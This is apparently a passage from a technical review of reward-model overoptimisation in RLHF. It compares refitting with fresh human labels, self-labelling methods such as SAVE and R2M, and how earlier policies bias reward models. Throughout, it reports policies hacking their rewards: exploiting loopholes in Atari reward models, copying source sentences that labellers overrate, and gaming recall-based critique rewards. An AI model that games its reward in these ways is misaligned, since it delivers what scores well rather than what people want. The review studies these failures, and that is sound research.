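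When all comparisons were pooled and each policy was trained from the starting policy, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the gold score at a given KL divergence rose. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, perhaps partly because 1,000 new comparisons double the pooled dataset in the second round but enlarge it by only a third in the fourth. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) reports a similar flattening for image generation, where no human provided the labels.

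### Which comparisons to keep

Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores. Its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence and was already visible in the second round. Using only the newest comparisons, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, also prevented the collapse at high KL divergence. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest. Allowing the same prompt to appear more than once in the sample made little difference.

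By the fourth round the pooled reward model had trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000 each, so some of its advantage must come from having more data. The extra data matters more than usual here, because Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than 1,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. Developers who start with hundreds of thousands of comparisons may therefore gain less from extra rounds than Wolf and colleagues did.

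However, the number of comparisons can't explain why the smaller datasets prevented the collapse, because a reward model fitted to 1,000 comparisons in the fourth round still worked at distances where one fitted to 1,000 comparisons in the first round had failed. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' test on datasets of equal size. Wolf and colleagues do not report a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's outputs, which would be needed to measure how much of the benefit of pooling comes from having more comparisons.

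Older comparisons are useful for another reason if every round restarts from the starting policy. The new policy's outputs first resemble those of the starting policy, and only later those of its predecessor. A reward model fitted only to its predecessor's outputs may guide the new policy poorly until then. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also found that a mixture of old and new preference data worked better than either alone, though its labels did not come from humans.

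With pooling, each reward model takes more compute to fit than the last. Over four rounds, the reward models train on ten batches of 1,000 comparisons (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), compared with four if each trains only on the newest batch.

### How to combine the reward models

A developer could keep the old reward models and combine them instead of pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their weights into a single model did significantly better than using the newest model alone.

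The models in an ensemble are usually fitted to similar data, and their random errors partly cancel. Here each model learned from a different policy's outputs. The first reward model extrapolates furthest on the fourth policy's outputs, but its score gets the same weight as the newest model's.

Taking the lowest score avoids some of this, because a bad output then gets a high score only if every model overrates it. But it penalises any good output that a single model underrates. It is also sensitive to the arbitrary constants in the scores. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the ranking depends on that model alone.

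With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both the average and the lowest score improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling. Combining models thus seems to work better once each is reasonably good. However, an ensemble has to run every model on every output during policy training, which may take more compute than pooling saves.

### Where to restart the policy

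Going back to the starting policy in every round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous policy was the worst. In those runs the reward models learned from samples of all rounds, and the policies became overoptimised again in the second round. Their mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With the same sampling of data but a fresh start each time, the policies improved in every round. (Wolf and colleagues also write that the final round beat the earlier ones for every method, which is hard to square with these runs.)

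They also tried a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's weights before and after training. It improved steadily on average and did better with larger reward models, but seeds that had become strongly overoptimised did not recover.

The earlier formula for training in stages suggests one reason. If each round continues from the last policy and uses it as the KL reference, the scores of every discarded reward model still affect the policy directly. If each round begins from the starting policy, earlier reward models affect the new policy only through the outputs that people labelled.

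This cannot be the whole explanation, because the formula also predicts that a good second reward model can repair the damage. In the earlier example, the first reward model overrates C, a rare and bad output. After training to λ = 2, C makes up 65% of outputs and the mean true reward is −3.07. If the second reward model scores everything correctly, training the same policy by a further λ = 1 reduces C to 0.7% of outputs and raises the mean true reward to 0.65. Training the starting policy to λ = 1 with the same correct reward model gives only 0.23. Under exact optimisation, the overoptimised policy ends with the higher true reward because the first reward model was right about B, the good output.

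In practice, PPO has difficulty bringing back outputs that the policy has almost stopped producing. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy: long training had made the outputs much less varied. This also makes the labels less useful, because comparing two nearly identical outputs reveals little about what people prefer.

Asghari and colleagues' experiments also suggest that fresh labels are not always enough. Earlier methods that updated the reward model throughout training did well for a while and then deteriorated sharply. They prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal. This changed only how the policy learns from the reward model's scores, so an outdated reward model cannot fully explain the deterioration.

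A fresh start discards all the policy training done so far, so each new policy has to relearn what the last one did well. It also limits the final result to what a single run from the starting policy can reach, whereas continued training could in principle go further.

Continuing from the previous policy did work for Ackermann and colleagues. Their first reward model had learned from far more comparisons, and their main PPO runs did not collapse. Continuing may therefore be safe, or even better than returning to the starting policy, if the earlier round stopped early enough. Wolf and colleagues likewise conclude that early stopping matters more for developers who do not return to the starting policy.

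### Why the gap reopens

Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, whichever options they chose. Their comparison of score distributions shows a similar pattern.

For this comparison they rescaled the proxy and gold scores to mean zero and variance one, and then computed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure of the difference between two distributions:

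$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(a,a')]+\mathbb E[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(a,b)]$$

Here a and a′ are proxy scores of randomly chosen outputs, b and b′ are gold scores, and k is a function that is largest when its two arguments are equal. With pooled data and fresh starts, the discrepancy in each round fell at first, as the policy came to resemble the one whose outputs had been labelled, then rose again at high KL divergence. The rise was fastest in the first round.

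This rough measure compares the two sets of scores without matching them output by output, so a reward model that scored three outputs 1, 0 and −1 would have no discrepancy even if the gold scores were −1, 0 and 1. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores can also raise the discrepancy without changing what the policy learns. In the final round, the discrepancy stayed low for reward models trained only on the newest comparisons, although their policies got lower gold scores than policies whose reward models were trained on pooled data. The rise at high KL divergence is a sign that the reward model is again scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on, but the size of the rise is a poor guide to the harm.

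Adding a fourth output, D, to the earlier example shows why an error can survive refitting. D is as bad as C, with a true reward of −5, but it starts with a probability of one in a million and the first reward model scores it 3. At the end of the first round, at λ = 2, D makes up about one output in 11,400, so there is an 84% chance that 1,000 pairs of outputs contain no D. The second reward model scores C correctly because labellers see C hundreds of times, but if they never see D, it still gives D a 3.

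| | First round | Second round, from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean true reward | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| λ at that point | 0.48 | 3.65 |
| KL divergence at that point (nats) | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Output that then takes over | C | D |

Refitting allows much stronger optimisation and a much better policy, but true reward falls again beyond λ = 3.65 and is −2.7 at λ = 6. The new labels correct the errors that the previous policy exposed, but the next policy exposes others because it is trained harder or along a different route. If the developers stop the second round at its best point, D makes up about 1.2% of outputs. The next 1,000 pairs will then contain D about 24 times, and a third reward model fitted to them can correct the error on D.

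To reduce overoptimisation in later rounds, developers can limit how far each policy moves before they collect new labels, or they can search for overrated outputs before the policy produces them often. Nie and colleagues describe the limit on movement as a choice of step size, large enough to make progress and small enough to avoid overfitting.

### When the labellers are wrong

A reward model that agreed with its labellers on every output could still reward the policy for bad outputs. Suppose that labellers judge outputs by r\* + h, where h is their systematic error. With enough labels on the right outputs, refitting brings r̂ to r\* + h rather than r\*. The labellers' error h then replaces the reward model's error in the covariance formula, so further optimisation lowers true reward if labellers overrate bad outputs strongly enough. If the labellers overrate C as the first reward model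 did, they will keep judging it to be worth 4. As C becomes common, they label it hundreds of times, and each refit leaves its score at 4.

Random labelling errors do less damage than a bias that labellers share. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice. The best output would then win only 95% of its comparisons with the worst, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that pair without allowing for these random answers would put them at most about 2.9 points apart. The order would still be right, and more labels would make it more certain, whereas a shared bias can reverse the order, and collecting more labels then reinforces the mistake.

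In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation, after 19 refits of the reward model, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% for posts and 60% to 40% for articles.

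The labellers had some reason for this, because the researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 8 of a supervised model's. The researchers also suspect that some labellers looked for copying as a quick way to judge a summary. The researchers had wanted a different kind of summary, but the continuous loop made quality control so hard that they failed to notice the problem. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time and with one another about 60% of the time.

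The same company's labellers also made the comparisons that favoured fresh labels over old ones. The results therefore show that these labellers preferred the summaries produced after refitting, but they are weaker evidence that the summaries were better. Ziegler and colleagues themselves call this kind of evaluation perilous.

Wolf and colleagues used their gold model to provide labels and to evaluate the final policies. Asghari and colleagues used their simulated labeller in the same two ways, so neither study can show what happens if the labeller is wrong.

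Christiano and colleagues came closer to testing this, because they ran the same loop with people and with simulated labellers who knew the true reward. In the Atari game Q\*bert, agents with simulated labels eventually did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The agent with human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, however, human labels helped the agent more than the game's own reward did, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

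Labels can also leave out what a policy needs to learn. When Bai and colleagues collected comparisons about harmful requests, they asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The policy could therefore learn what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of thoughtful refusals, such as those that explain the problem with the request. More rounds with the same question would have added more comparisons of the same kind. Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best reply instead.

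Nie and colleagues try to address such biases before fitting the reward model. They filter pairs of replies by differences in length and number of emojis, since people may favour such features regardless of quality. This only works for biases developers already know about. It also doesn't change the target, which in their case is engagement. A more accurate model of engagement is not necessarily a more accurate model of what is good for users.

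Like reward-model error, labeller error depends on the policy, because optimisation favours outputs that labellers overrate. An error rate measured on the starting policy's outputs may therefore be far too low for a later policy. Better policies can also make judging harder. Asghari and colleagues expect responses to become too complex for people to compare unaided, and suggest having an AI system explain why one response is better and people check the explanation. They did not test this, and its success would depend on whether people can judge the explanations.

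## Updating the reward model during training without new human labels

Collecting human labels in rounds is slow and expensive, so several methods update the reward model during policy training without new ones. The policy already produces fresh outputs as it trains, but their true rewards are much harder to get, so the most important feature of each method is where its labels come from.

Suppose nobody has labelled C, the rare output with a score of 4 in the earlier example, and its true value could be either 4 or −5. The old comparisons, the reward model, the policy and its outputs are the same in both cases, so an update that uses only these gives C the same new score in both. That score is wrong by 4.5 or more in at least one case.

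Such an update can still help, because the old comparisons or the models' pretraining may contain evidence that the reward model has not used. For example, labellers may have disliked outputs that resemble C. This evidence can only make one world more likely than the other. Finding out which one is real requires a label, a check or some other measurement of the true reward.

### Reusing the old comparisons

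Importance weighting reuses old comparisons by changing how much each one counts. MetaRM, the method that Dou and colleagues propose, also uses unlabelled responses from the current policy. Each update has two steps:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

Here θ is the reward model's parameters, η and α are step sizes, J measures how far apart the scores of the new responses are, and L is the usual loss on the old comparisons. The method temporarily moves the parameters in the direction that spreads the new scores, finds the change that would reduce L from there, and applies that change to the original parameters. The aim is a reward model that still predicts the old comparisons but also distinguishes between the new responses.

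Swapping the scores of two new responses leaves J unchanged, so the spreading step provides no information about which response is better. That information has to come from the old comparisons and from how the network generalises. If the scores are close because the responses are about equally good, spreading them creates score differences that don't reflect differences in quality.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* introduces DIAL, which trains the reward model to produce similar internal features for old and new outputs. A second network estimates the distance between the two sets of features, and the reward model learns to reduce this distance while still fitting the old comparisons. This is meant to let the same scoring rule work for both sets of outputs.

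This uses information about what the new outputs look like, but not about how good they are. Matching the features too closely can also do harm. Suppose 10% of the old outputs and 90% of the new ones are good. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, so do the scores. A reward model that scores every old output correctly will then give high scores to only 10% of the new ones, and score at least 80% of them wrongly. This matters because training is meant to make good outputs more common. Partial matching is safer, and true reward rose faster with continual adaptation in the paper's experiment, so the old comparisons probably contained information that the frozen reward model had not learned.

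### Letting the models label new outputs

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) proposes training the reward model on the policy's new outputs, using synthetic preferences between them or an unsupervised loss that improves the model's internal representation of them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, take the labels from the reward model's own scores. Their method, SAVE, samples 16 responses to each prompt. A small addition to the reward model, the value head, learns to predict the average score for the prompt, and this prediction V serves as an anchor. Responses that score above the anchor become positive examples (P), and those below it become negative examples (N). The reward model then minimises

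$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{y\in P}\log\frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y'\in P}e^{\hat r(y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{V}}{e^{V}+\sum_{y\in N}e^{\hat r(y)}}$$

which pushes positive examples above the anchor and negative ones below it. A filter ignores responses near the anchor, at first those within about 1.1 points of it. The margin then shrinks, and in the second half of training every response counts.

The anchor can keep the reward model from learning to prefer one correct answer over another because of its wording. When a prompt asked for the topic of a passage, the policy's answers included "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which are both correct. The reward model scored them 7.47 and 7.72, and the anchor was 5.38. A method that treats the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest would teach the reward model to prefer one wording, but SAVE counts both as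 positive because both scores are above the anchor. SAVE would also count both as positive if they were wrong and had these scores.

To show how SAVE treats an overrated output, we can use groups of 16 responses in roughly the proportions from the earlier example at λ = 1 and λ = 2. A is mediocre and scores 0, B is good and scores 1, and C is bad but scores 4. We assume that the anchor equals the group's mean score, that the filter removes nothing, and that each output's score can change independently.

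| | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 12 A, 3 B, 1 C | 3 A, 3 B, 10 C |
| Anchor | 0.44 | 2.69 |
| Positive examples | B and C | C |
| Negative examples | A | A and B |
| Effect on B's score | rises | falls |
| Effect on C's score | falls towards B's | rises slightly |

At λ = 1, the update helps because the loss evens out the scores of positive examples, which lowers C's inflated score. The correction stops once C's score equals B's, although B's true reward is 6 points higher. At λ = 2, C is so common that it raises the anchor above B's score. B, the good output, is then treated as a negative example, and its score falls about 2.7 times as fast as the mediocre output's. SAVE can therefore shrink an error while the bad output is rare, but it reinforces the error once that output becomes common enough.

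Wang, Wu and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that policy training supplies useful hard examples, because it moves the policy towards outputs that raise the reward model's loss. Their proof assumes that this loss rises with the reward model's true error. But the loss depends only on scores and the anchor, so for the group at λ = 2 it has the same value whether C is excellent or terrible.

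*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as an extra input. Hidden states are the internal activations the policy computes as it processes a response. A new attention layer combines them with the reward model's own representation. Only this layer and the final scoring layer change during training, which keeps the computation low.

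The policy may represent something about a response that the reward model does not, such as whether a claim in it is false. The policy's hidden states can therefore give the reward model new information without new human labels. But the reward model still has to learn how to interpret them, and R2M trains it on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group. The attention layer learns to treat the hidden states that accompany the highest-scoring response as signs of quality.

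R2M also adds an entropy term to the loss, because the scores within a group tend to become nearly identical late in training. The term standardises the scores, so as written it stays the same even if every gap between them grows tenfold. It is lowest when one response scores far above the rest, and that response might well be C. Huang and colleagues argue that the term amplifies only real differences in quality, since random noise averages out. This is a fair argument for random errors, but it doesn't cover the overrating of C, which isn't random.

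### What the reported gains measure

SAVE raised the reward model's mean accuracy on six public benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% when a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters supplied the responses, and to 76.7% with an older 3-billion-parameter policy. These benchmarks have their own labels, so the gain isn't just greater consistency with the reward model's own scores. The largest improvement, 2.3 points, was on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in quality and bias towards style. On PPE Preference, which tests agreement with preferences, accuracy rose by 0.2 points with the newer policy and fell by 0.9 with the older one.

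Several comparisons help to locate the source of the gain. The last three rows below use the newer policy.

| Further training of the reward model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| Existing preference data | 76.4% |
| Pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.1% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE with a policy in training | 77.3% |

With a frozen policy, SAVE did about as well as more training on existing labels. Training the policy added another 0.8 points, which fits the claim that a changing policy supplies more informative examples. But the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence for that claim, because the results have no error bars and switching to either of two other reinforcement learning algorithms lowered the result by 0.5 or 0.8 points.

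R2M's gains are larger. On held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with hidden states from a Qwen policy and to 78.6% with those from a Llama policy. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the policy's answers with a reference model's, the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. The win rate was only 25.4% when Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information.

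Without them, self-labelling achieved less. In one comparison only the scoring layer learned from self-made pairs, and the win rate reached 31.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute this limited gain to the labels, which come from the reward model itself. On summaries of Reddit posts the same procedure lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 66.9%, while R2M raised it to 81.6%. (Further training on labelled comparisons also lowered it, to 67.3%, so self-made labels may not be the only culprit.)

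Wang, Wu and colleagues ran R2M as a baseline and found a smaller benefit. With the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy and algorithm as the original test, the length-adjusted win rate rose by 1.1 points instead of 3.1, and the unadjusted win rate fell by 3.4 points. The two tests used different reward models and reference answers, so the results don't contradict each other, but R2M's benefit depends on the setting.

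Measuring accuracy on a public benchmark also doesn't test the main worry. The pairs are fixed and do not come from the policy that the reward model has just helped to train. A reward model could improve on all six benchmarks and still overrate C, because C isn't in any of them.

Win rates are more relevant because they use the trained policy's own outputs. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, the Qwen3 policy had a win rate of 31.9% before reinforcement learning. Training against the frozen reward model lowered this to 30.2%, while training with SAVE raised it to 33.5%. SAVE may have prevented some overoptimisation. It could do this without new information because, when the scores of the better responses are more even, the policy gains less from favouring one with an extreme score. But the judge was another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which may overrate some of the same outputs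 as the reward model. Wang, Wu and colleagues say that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

None of these results comes from a direct test, which would collect outputs that the frozen reward model overrates and check whether the updates lower their scores. The closest evidence concerns policies trained with their own confidence or majority votes as the reward. According to the summary in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that such training can bring early gains but mostly sharpens the model's initial distribution, and that performance often rises and then falls when confidence doesn't match correctness. This would be expected if the training adds no information about which confident answers are wrong.

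### Updates with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer and will detect a wrong one however highly the reward model scores it. Gao, Chen and colleagues use such checks to update IPVRM, a reward model that judges unfinished solutions by predicting whether the final answer will be correct. They label each partial solution with the final result, so a poor step counts as successful if the policy later recovers from it.

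The correct prediction of whether a partial solution will succeed depends on which policy finishes it. Suppose the starting policy completes a half-finished proof correctly 20% of the time and the trained policy does so 60% of the time. A reward model that correctly predicted 20% at the start is now wrong, although the text hasn't changed. This differs from covariate shift, where only the inputs change, and no amount of data from the starting policy would fix the error.

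Correct labels from the current policy turned out not to be enough. Most responses to an easy prompt are correct and most responses to a hard one are wrong, so the labels are very unbalanced. Gao, Chen and colleagues therefore make two adjustments, based on the share μ of responses to a prompt that are correct:

- Each correct response gets a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong one a weight of μ. If three of four responses are correct, they get 0.25 each and the wrong one gets 0.75, so both sides have the same total weight.
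- The loss adds log(μ/(1 − μ)) to the reward model's score, which is 1.1 in this case. This accounts for how easy the prompt is, and the reward model can concentrate on differences between responses to it.

An experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, compared five settings. Naive updates, which used neither adjustment, quickly reduced the reward model's accuracy towards chance and left the policy worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Either adjustment alone stabilised training and recovered meaningful gains, but using both worked best.

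The second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, and measured the policy's mean accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 14.7% with an older type of reward model and naive updates, 15.4% with IPVRM and naive updates, and 16.7% with IPVRM and both adjustments. Training on the checker's verdicts alone with a standard algorithm gave 14.5%, so naive updates do not always do serious harm. The experiment had no frozen reward model for comparison, and neither experiment's results include variation between repeated runs.

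The collapse happened even though every final answer had a reliable label. The policy's reward also directly included the checker's result, which should have limited the damage from a bad reward model. Methods that create their own labels have neither advantage, so their updates need to be balanced at least as carefully. The success of balanced updates also doesn't carry over to tasks without a checker. Gao, Chen and colleagues say developers would need a frozen reward model or costly human evaluation for those tasks.

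### One human critique, many labels

When a task has no answer key, a small set of human-written material can do a similar job. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to judge pairs of answers by writing a critique and picking the better answer. Even strong models gave flawed critiques for roughly 20–30% of their correct choices, so the method also rewards critiques that make the same main points as a human critique of the same two answers.

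Human critiques exist for only part of the training data, so a second model learns to predict this reward for the rest. This model is called MetaRM but is unrelated to the method of the same name by Dou and colleagues. At each training step, the policy writes new critiques of the pairs that have a human critique. GPT-5 mini compares the new critiques with the human ones, and MetaRM learns from the results before it scores the critiques of the other pairs.

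One human critique can serve as the reference for grading any number of later ones without more human work, and each comparison adds information that the policy and MetaRM did not produce. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini judged whether a critique was sound with 49% accuracy when it had no human critique for comparison and 86% when it had one. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to explain unless the human text supplies much of the information.

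Wang, Wang and colleagues also measured MetaRM's accuracy during training, using comparisons with human critiques of held-out examples. MetaRM stayed accurate when they updated it continually. When they trained it only on the starting policy's critiques, its accuracy was similar at first but gradually fell. This evidence is more direct than a benchmark average because it concerns the outputs MetaRM has to score during training, but it covers only the dataset that supplied the human critiques.

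On seven benchmarks, rewarding good critiques raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's mean accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, which is not the average of the seven scores it lists.) When MetaRM was also updated on pairs without human critiques, using labels based only on whether the judge had picked the right answer, the average was 63.3%, so these extra labels did not measurably improve it.

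A model can still game a reward based on human critiques. Rewarding recall, the share of the human's points that a critique covers, tended to cause reward hacking. The final method instead uses a measure that also penalises points absent from the human critique, though this can penalise correct points that the human missed.

Updating a reward model on tasks with checkable answers may also improve its scores on tasks without them. The technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a critic that is updated on the policy's outputs for checkable tasks and also used to judge open-ended ones. This can correct errors that the critic makes on both kinds of task, such as giving a high score to a confident but invalid argument. However, mathematics problems are unlikely to reveal that the critic overrates flattery.

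## How earlier policies leave their mark on the reward model

New labels cover only outputs that some policy has already produced, whether the labels come from people, a program that checks answers or another model. Two developers can therefore use the same refitting procedure, the same labellers and the same number of labels, and still get different reward models because they paused training to collect labels at different points.

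### One procedure, different reward models

In the earlier example, the first reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C, a rare and bad output, a 4 instead of a −5. Suppose three developers begin with this reward model and the same starting policy. One collects labels before any training, one trains to λ = 0.5 first, and one trains to λ = 1 first. Each has people label 100 outputs and then refits the reward model. For simplicity, assume that one labelled C is enough to correct its score, which otherwise stays at 4. All three then go back to the starting policy and train it to λ = 2 on their refitted reward models.

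| Labels collected at | True reward of the labelled policy | Chance that the labels include C | Expected true reward after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.09 | 10% | −2.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.12 | 50% | −1.3 |
| λ = 1 | 0.00 | 99% | 0.4 |

The last column averages two results: a true reward of 0.45 if the developer's labels include C, and −3.07 if they don't. Even two developers who both stop at λ = 0.5 have a 50% chance of getting different reward models.

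The three labelled policies are about equally good, and the one that leads to the best reward model is slightly worse than the others. A policy's quality is therefore a poor guide to when to stop and collect labels.

But more training before labelling isn't always better. At λ = 4, only about one output in 1,400 isn't C, so there is a 93% chance that all 100 outputs are C. If they are all C, people have nothing to compare C with, so its score stays at 4. Old comparisons can't correct the score either if none of them includes C.

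### Better samplers, worse relearners

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) studied this dependence on history by training two kinds of policy. The *sampler* trains alongside the reward model and supplies the behaviour that labellers compare. The *relearner* is a new policy that starts from random weights and trains on the frozen reward model after reward learning ends. If the reward model describes the task well, the relearner should earn about as much true reward as the sampler.

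McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for forceful movements. In every run, a simulated labeller compared 2,000 pairs of short clips, spread over 50 batches. The runs differed only in how long the sampler trained, from 1 million steps in total (20,000 between batches of labels) to 8 million (160,000 between batches). For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each reward model.

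Samplers with larger budgets earned more true reward, but the relearners trained on their reward models earned less. Ranking these reward models by their samplers' true reward would therefore have put them in the wrong order for training new policies.

McKinney and colleagues think the comparisons are the cause. In an example dataset from the largest budget, nearly all the clips had a high true reward, while a dataset from the smallest budget covered the range from bad to good more evenly. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and so guides a new policy poorly, because that policy starts by moving at random.

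The sampler never needed the final reward model to guide its first steps, because it had learned them from earlier versions, when its own clumsy movements made up most of the data. It learned from 50 successive reward models, while the relearner has only the last one.

This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis. A direct test would be to add comparisons of clumsy movement to a large-budget dataset and check whether the relearners improve.

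More training before labelling improved the reward model in the example with C and made it worse in HalfCheetah. The coverage of the labelled data can explain both results. Only a trained policy produces C often, while clumsy running is typical of an untrained one. A policy trained from scratch produces both kinds of behaviour, so its reward model needs to be accurate on both.

### Results in grid worlds

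McKinney and colleagues also used small grid worlds, where they could solve for the relearner's policy directly. In one, a wall with a narrow gap divides the grid in two, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside half. Samplers usually stay there, so the comparisons contain little data on the outside cells and hardly constrain their scores. A neural network can then score some outside cells higher than any cell the sampler visited, which leads the relearner to them.

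With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the scores of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves did about equally well with one network or five, so their performance did not reveal the problem with using a single network.

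Averaging an ensemble only reduces the errors that differ between its networks. If no comparison includes the outside half and all five networks extrapolate wrongly in the same direction, their average is also wrong.

Longer training of the sampler did no visible harm in a simpler grid with a single rewarding cell. Samplers and relearners both improved with more training and then levelled off, and the relearners did slightly better than the samplers. McKinney and colleagues suggest that only two outcomes are likely in such a small world. Either the sampler finds the best policy for the current reward model in every round, in which case the relearner finds it too, or the sampler explores too little and reward learning fails completely. A gradual decline like the one seen in HalfCheetah would therefore be unlikely.

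The reward model in this grid did get worse by another measure, its EPIC distance from the true reward, which began to grow after 400,000 steps. EPIC compares two reward functions after removing differences in scale and certain others that can't change the best policy. A reward model can therefore drift from the true reward without harming the policies trained on it.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell give an example of such a harmless error in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained a reward model for a grid where an agent has to reach a goal block, which disappears from view when the agent covers it. The reward model learned to give a 1 when no goal block was visible and a 0 otherwise, which matched the true reward when there was only one goal. In a grid with two goals, its score was about 0 when the agent reached one of them and slightly negative elsewhere. These incorrect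 scores were still in the right order, and policies trained on them did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward model would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because a policy would learn to go to that object.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Relearners can also fail in more complex tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, most of them collected during training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

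New agents trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though the finished model had learned from every label before the new agents started. The new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed.

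During the original training, labellers could penalise the use of a loophole as soon as the agent used it often enough to appear in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when labelling had stopped. With continued labelling, they sometimes saw performance drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose.

The new agents lacked both fresh labels and the original agent's training history, so the comparison can't show how much each absence contributed to the failure. It does show that a reward model can work well for one agent and still contain loopholes that agent never used.

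Labels can also reflect the policy at the time of labelling. Ibarz and colleagues told their labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the labels suggest that people also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating useless behaviour. Labels given to encourage an early policy stay in the dataset, so the reward model can still reward the same behaviour when the policy should have moved on.

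Earlier policies can also affect the scale of the scores. Comparisons don't determine this scale in these experiments, so Ibarz and colleagues regularly rescaled the reward model to give its scores a fixed spread over all the labelled clips. If earlier policies produced clips of similar quality, the raw spread is small and rescaling magnifies the remaining differences. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, magnifying the scores has the same effect as increasing λ.

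### When relearners do well

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with new policies. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, learns a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward function. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and refit the correction to all the preferences collected so far.

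Newly initialised policies were trained on the repaired rewards to test for the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found. In simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, these policies came close to the best attainable true reward. When training continued for more steps than the repair had used, true reward held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task.

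Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used in the repair. This makes sense because the comparisons tested the reward only on policies trained for about that long. But the number of steps is only a rough guide, since a different algorithm or a larger learning rate may move the policy further in the same number of steps.

Two things may explain why these relearners did better than those in HalfCheetah. The handwritten reward can still give sensible scores to behaviour that no label covers, if the learned correction is small there. The reference policy also adds its own behaviour to every batch of comparisons, so the data aren't limited to what the latest policy does.

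Another experiment gives some support to the idea that the reference policy matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced half of each batch with comparisons between two runs of the current policy. Early results got worse in the pandemic task and in a small grid world, although the pandemic policies ended up better than before. In the insulin task, later results got worse. The experiment tested policies trained during the repair, but not new policies trained afterwards. All the experiments used simulated labels, and the main results and the retraining tests used three random seeds.

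### Errors that multiply and errors that vanish

Training a policy on a wrong score also changes the chance that later labels will correct it. Casper and colleagues describe a feedback effect in which features that the reward model overrates become more common in later data, while features that it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and they are hard to correct with new labels once the policy has stopped producing varied outputs.

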